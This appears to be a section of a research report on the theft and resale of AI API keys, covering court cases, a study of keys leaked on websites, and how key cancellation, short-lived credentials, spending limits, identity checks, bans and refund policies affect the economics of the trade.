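No later case centred on the resale of stolen AI keys seems to have become public. In September 2026, Microsoft and a health-sector non-profit won a court order against EvilTokens, an AI service that helped criminals break into accounts and search stolen mailboxes. The service charged $1,500 to join and $500 a month. British police arrested two men and released them on bail (Greig, 2026, *Two arrested in UK after Microsoft takedown of ‘Eviltokens’ AI-chatbot for cybercriminals*). The case shows that courts and police can act quickly against a criminal AI service, but EvilTokens sold a tool for fraud rather than access to other people's AI accounts.

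American agencies have also accused six Chinese AI companies of extracting the capabilities of American models on an industrial scale, according to International Business Times UK's *US Names Six Chinese AI Firms* (2026). This was an official warning, not a prosecution. Some of the alleged extraction went through resellers. Anthropic claims that three Chinese labs used proxy services to get around its regional restrictions (Fortune, 2026), but those services did not necessarily use stolen keys.

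The closest precedent is Microsoft's action in 2023 against Storm-1152, a group in Vietnam that had created about 750 million fraudulent Microsoft accounts for sale. Microsoft says that seizing the group's infrastructure and improving detection reduced fraudulent sign-ups by about 60%, but it does not say how long the reduction lasted. According to Microsoft's law firm, Cahill (2024), the defendants violated the first injunction against them, and Microsoft obtained a second in July 2024.

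No one has announced a seizure, lawsuit or arrest involving Jet Night or the storefront that Pillar Security described. Both may have closed or changed their names, since a relay can move to a new domain as easily as an attack-for-hire service can. Criminals were still using stolen keys in the autumn of 2026, when Pogorelec reported on the scanning tool that runs on them.

### Finding and cancelling leaked keys

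A provider can make a stolen key worthless without identifying the thief. Code-hosting sites scan for keys that customers published by accident, and some cloud companies automatically disable leaked keys or warn their owners.

*Keys on Doormats* (Demir, Vekaria and colleagues, 2026) provides the best measurement of how many keys still leak. The researchers searched September 2025 records of about 10 million websites for keys in everything a visitor's browser would download. They checked each possible key with a harmless request to the service that had issued it, and found 1,748 working keys for 14 services, including 181 for OpenAI and 283 for Amazon's cloud. Most were in JavaScript, the code that runs in the visitor's browser. Developers had often kept the key out of their public code, but the software that prepared the website for publication copied it into the published site.

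The keys had been exposed for an average of 12 months, and some for five years. The average probably overstates how long a typical leaked key survives, because a search on one date is more likely to catch keys that stay up longer. If 100 keys leaked every month, and 90 disappeared after a month while ten stayed for 20 months, there would be 90 short-lived keys and 200 long-lived ones on the web at any time. The long-lived keys would make up 10% of the leaks but 69% of what the search finds.

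Many leaked keys had stopped working. Only 181 of the 1,037 strings that looked like OpenAI keys were still valid, and 283 of the 1,515 that looked like Amazon keys. Demir and colleagues say that most of the rest were real keys that somebody had already cancelled or replaced. The study cannot show whether the provider or the owner did this, or whether a thief used the key first. Amazon and Azure keys tended to stay exposed for less time than keys for some other services, possibly because of automatic detection.

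The researchers then sent 9,746 e-mails to the owners and managed to notify 1,727 websites. They checked the keys every day for two weeks and again after about six months.

| Time since first e-mail | Keys still on websites | Keys that still worked |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,405 | 1,175 |
| 14 days | 706 | 865 |
| 172 days | 1,019 | 660 |

(The starting totals differ, probably because three services blocked some of the checks.)

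Half of the keys disappeared from the websites within two weeks of the warning, compared with about 10% in the first month without one. Among OpenAI keys, 71% disappeared. But owners cancelled only 26% of all the working keys in those two weeks, and 56% still worked after six months. Deleting a key from a website does not stop anyone who has already copied it from using it, and old versions of the page may remain in public archives. Some keys later reappeared, which the researchers attribute to accidents. The researchers had no comparison group of unwarned owners, so some of the cancellations might have happened anyway.

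A few owners said they had left their keys active because they thought the keys were safe to publish, and one had disguised the key so that scanners would not notice it. The researchers suggest that others used the same key for several purposes and would have had to repair each one after cancelling it. A provider that cancels keys automatically may likewise shut down a paying customer's product. Automatic cancellation is still probably the better choice for a key on a public website, because Unit 42 has seen thieves use exposed credentials within minutes.

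Scanning public pages can't catch a key that an infostealer copied from a developer's laptop. To detect that kind of theft, the provider has to notice unusual use, such as a sudden jump in requests or a model the customer has never used before. There seem to be no published figures on how often AI providers catch theft this way or how long it takes.

### Why a shorter key lifetime hurts a mixer

Demir and colleagues recommend that providers issue short-lived credentials and replace them automatically. Microsoft similarly advises customers to replace keys regularly or, for live services, to have software log in through Microsoft's identity system.

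The earlier pooling formula shows how this would affect a mixer. Suppose, as before, that the mixer needs 50 working keys at all times and earns $80 an hour from each.

| Average key lifetime | Thefts needed per day | Income from each key |
|---|---|---|
| Three weeks | 2.4 | $40,320 |
| One day | 50 | $1,920 |
| One hour | 1,200 | $80 |

If the mixer had found all 181 working OpenAI keys in the study, they would have lasted about 11 weeks at the longest lifetime and less than four hours at the shortest. The mixer would then have to find more, and every theft takes some time or money and risks detection.

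Automation can reduce the work of stealing replacement keys. Malicious software packages that spread by themselves may collect thousands of credentials with little extra effort, so a mixer might keep operating after a tenfold fall in key lifetime if thefts rise tenfold too. Short-lived credentials also give little protection against a thief who has the login that creates them. Unit 42 found intruders using developers' accounts to make new keys, which lets them replace each key as it expires.

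A mixer can also switch to sources of cheap access that cancelling leaked keys does not affect. These include the other sources described earlier, and the unused allowances and educational discounts that *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* adds.

Despite these limits, an AI provider can cut off a stolen key by refusing its next request. No outside provider can cut off an affiliate who has bought access to a company's network, because the affiliate uses the company's own computers. The company has to discover the intruder and close every way in, and changing the stolen password may not be enough if the intruder has installed a backdoor. Such access can therefore stay valuable for months.

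Hijacked GPU clusters fall between these two cases. A cloud company can switch off machines it rents out, but nobody outside the victim organization can easily switch off machines in the victim's own building.

### Spending limits and alerts

A spending alert sends a message when the bill passes a set amount, while a hard limit makes the provider refuse further requests. The difference is large when a theft is fast. On the most expensive days in Google's cases, charges averaged more than $4,100 an hour. At that rate, if an alert went out at $1,000 on a Friday evening and nobody read it for 60 hours, the victim would owe about another $250,000. A hard limit of $1,000 would stop the theft at around that amount, or somewhat more if the provider's usage records lagged.

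Hard spending limits also reduce what a key is worth to a criminal. A relay selling at 60% off can earn at most $400 from a key with $1,000 left to spend. It would need a thousand such keys to run up the $1 million in charges that thieves have caused with one victim's access.

Some companies avoid hard limits because such limits also stop legitimate use. An online shop whose AI assistant becomes unexpectedly popular would lose the assistant on its busiest day. A thief could also use up the allowance to take the service offline. Separate limits for each key would reduce both problems, since one stolen or unusually busy key would not use up the company's whole budget.

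A limit is useless if the thief can remove it, as intruders did in some of Unit 42's cases. A provider could require a second person's approval, or a one-day delay, before raising a limit sharply. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of losses with and without hard limits, but they should greatly reduce losses when thefts are fast and owners are slow to notice.

### Identity checks, bans and regional blocks

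Identity checks mainly address fake accounts. Anthropic's checks make it more expensive to open accounts in bulk, although middlemen recruit real people to pass them. Anthropic has not published the number of fraudulent accounts before and after it introduced the checks. The checks do little about stolen keys, because those keys belong to real customers who would pass.

Account bans can remove many fake accounts at once. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic identified about 24,000 fraudulent accounts linked to the Chinese labs DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. However, the resellers that Anthropic accused had prepared for bans. One ran tens of thousands of accounts simultaneously and spread its requests across them and across several cloud companies. If a reseller has 20,000 accounts, banning 100 reduces its capacity by only 0.5%. Banning most of them in one day would do far more damage,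 because the reseller would have no time to replace them. A provider may therefore do better to wait until it has found most of a reseller's accounts before banning them, although it gives away more inference in the meantime.

Regional blocks probably increase the trade, because they send some customers to relays. gogoduck912 cites an estimate that Anthropic's ban on Chinese-owned companies cost it hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and some of that lost demand presumably went to relays. The blocks may still make it harder for particular companies to use the models, which is their main purpose. Judging that would require estimating how much those companies would have used the models without the blocks, and no one has published such an evaluation.

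### Who pays for the theft

Providers usually bill the customer first for stolen usage. Microsoft's standard agreement makes customers responsible for any use by their "end users" that breaks the agreement. A victim could argue that a thief is not an end user, but only after the charges had appeared. Unit 42 found that victims had very little chance of recovering their money. Providers do not publish how often they refund stolen usage, so the number of victims who pay in full is unknown.

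In its lawsuit, Microsoft listed the value of the services Storm-2139 had taken as more than $5,000, alongside what it had spent on the investigation. Including the value of the services suggests that Microsoft's customers had not paid for all of the stolen usage. But the $5,000 figure reflects a legal threshold, so it doesn't show the total loss or how Microsoft and its customers split it.

Refund practice affects how hard providers and customers try to prevent theft. Suppose a thief uses $100,000 of inference that costs the provider $40,000 to produce. The provider makes $60,000 if the victim pays the whole bill, and it loses money only if it refunds more than 60% of the bill, up to $40,000 for a full refund. This leaves out the customers it may lose by demanding payment and the legitimate requests it may have to turn away while thieves are using its machines.

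If providers gave everyone full refunds, customers would have less reason to protect their keys, and some might falsely report a theft to avoid paying for their own use. A provider could instead promise refunds to customers who had set a hard limit and had not published their key. This would give customers a reason to take basic precautions and the provider a reason to catch the thefts that happen anyway.

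Slow billing makes the problem worse, because a company that checks its AI costs once a month may not notice a theft for several weeks. If the thief switches on a service the company has never used, that use may not appear in the figures its staff normally check. Providers could fairly easily test whether low default limits reduce losses by setting them for a random half of new customers and comparing the two groups' losses after a year.
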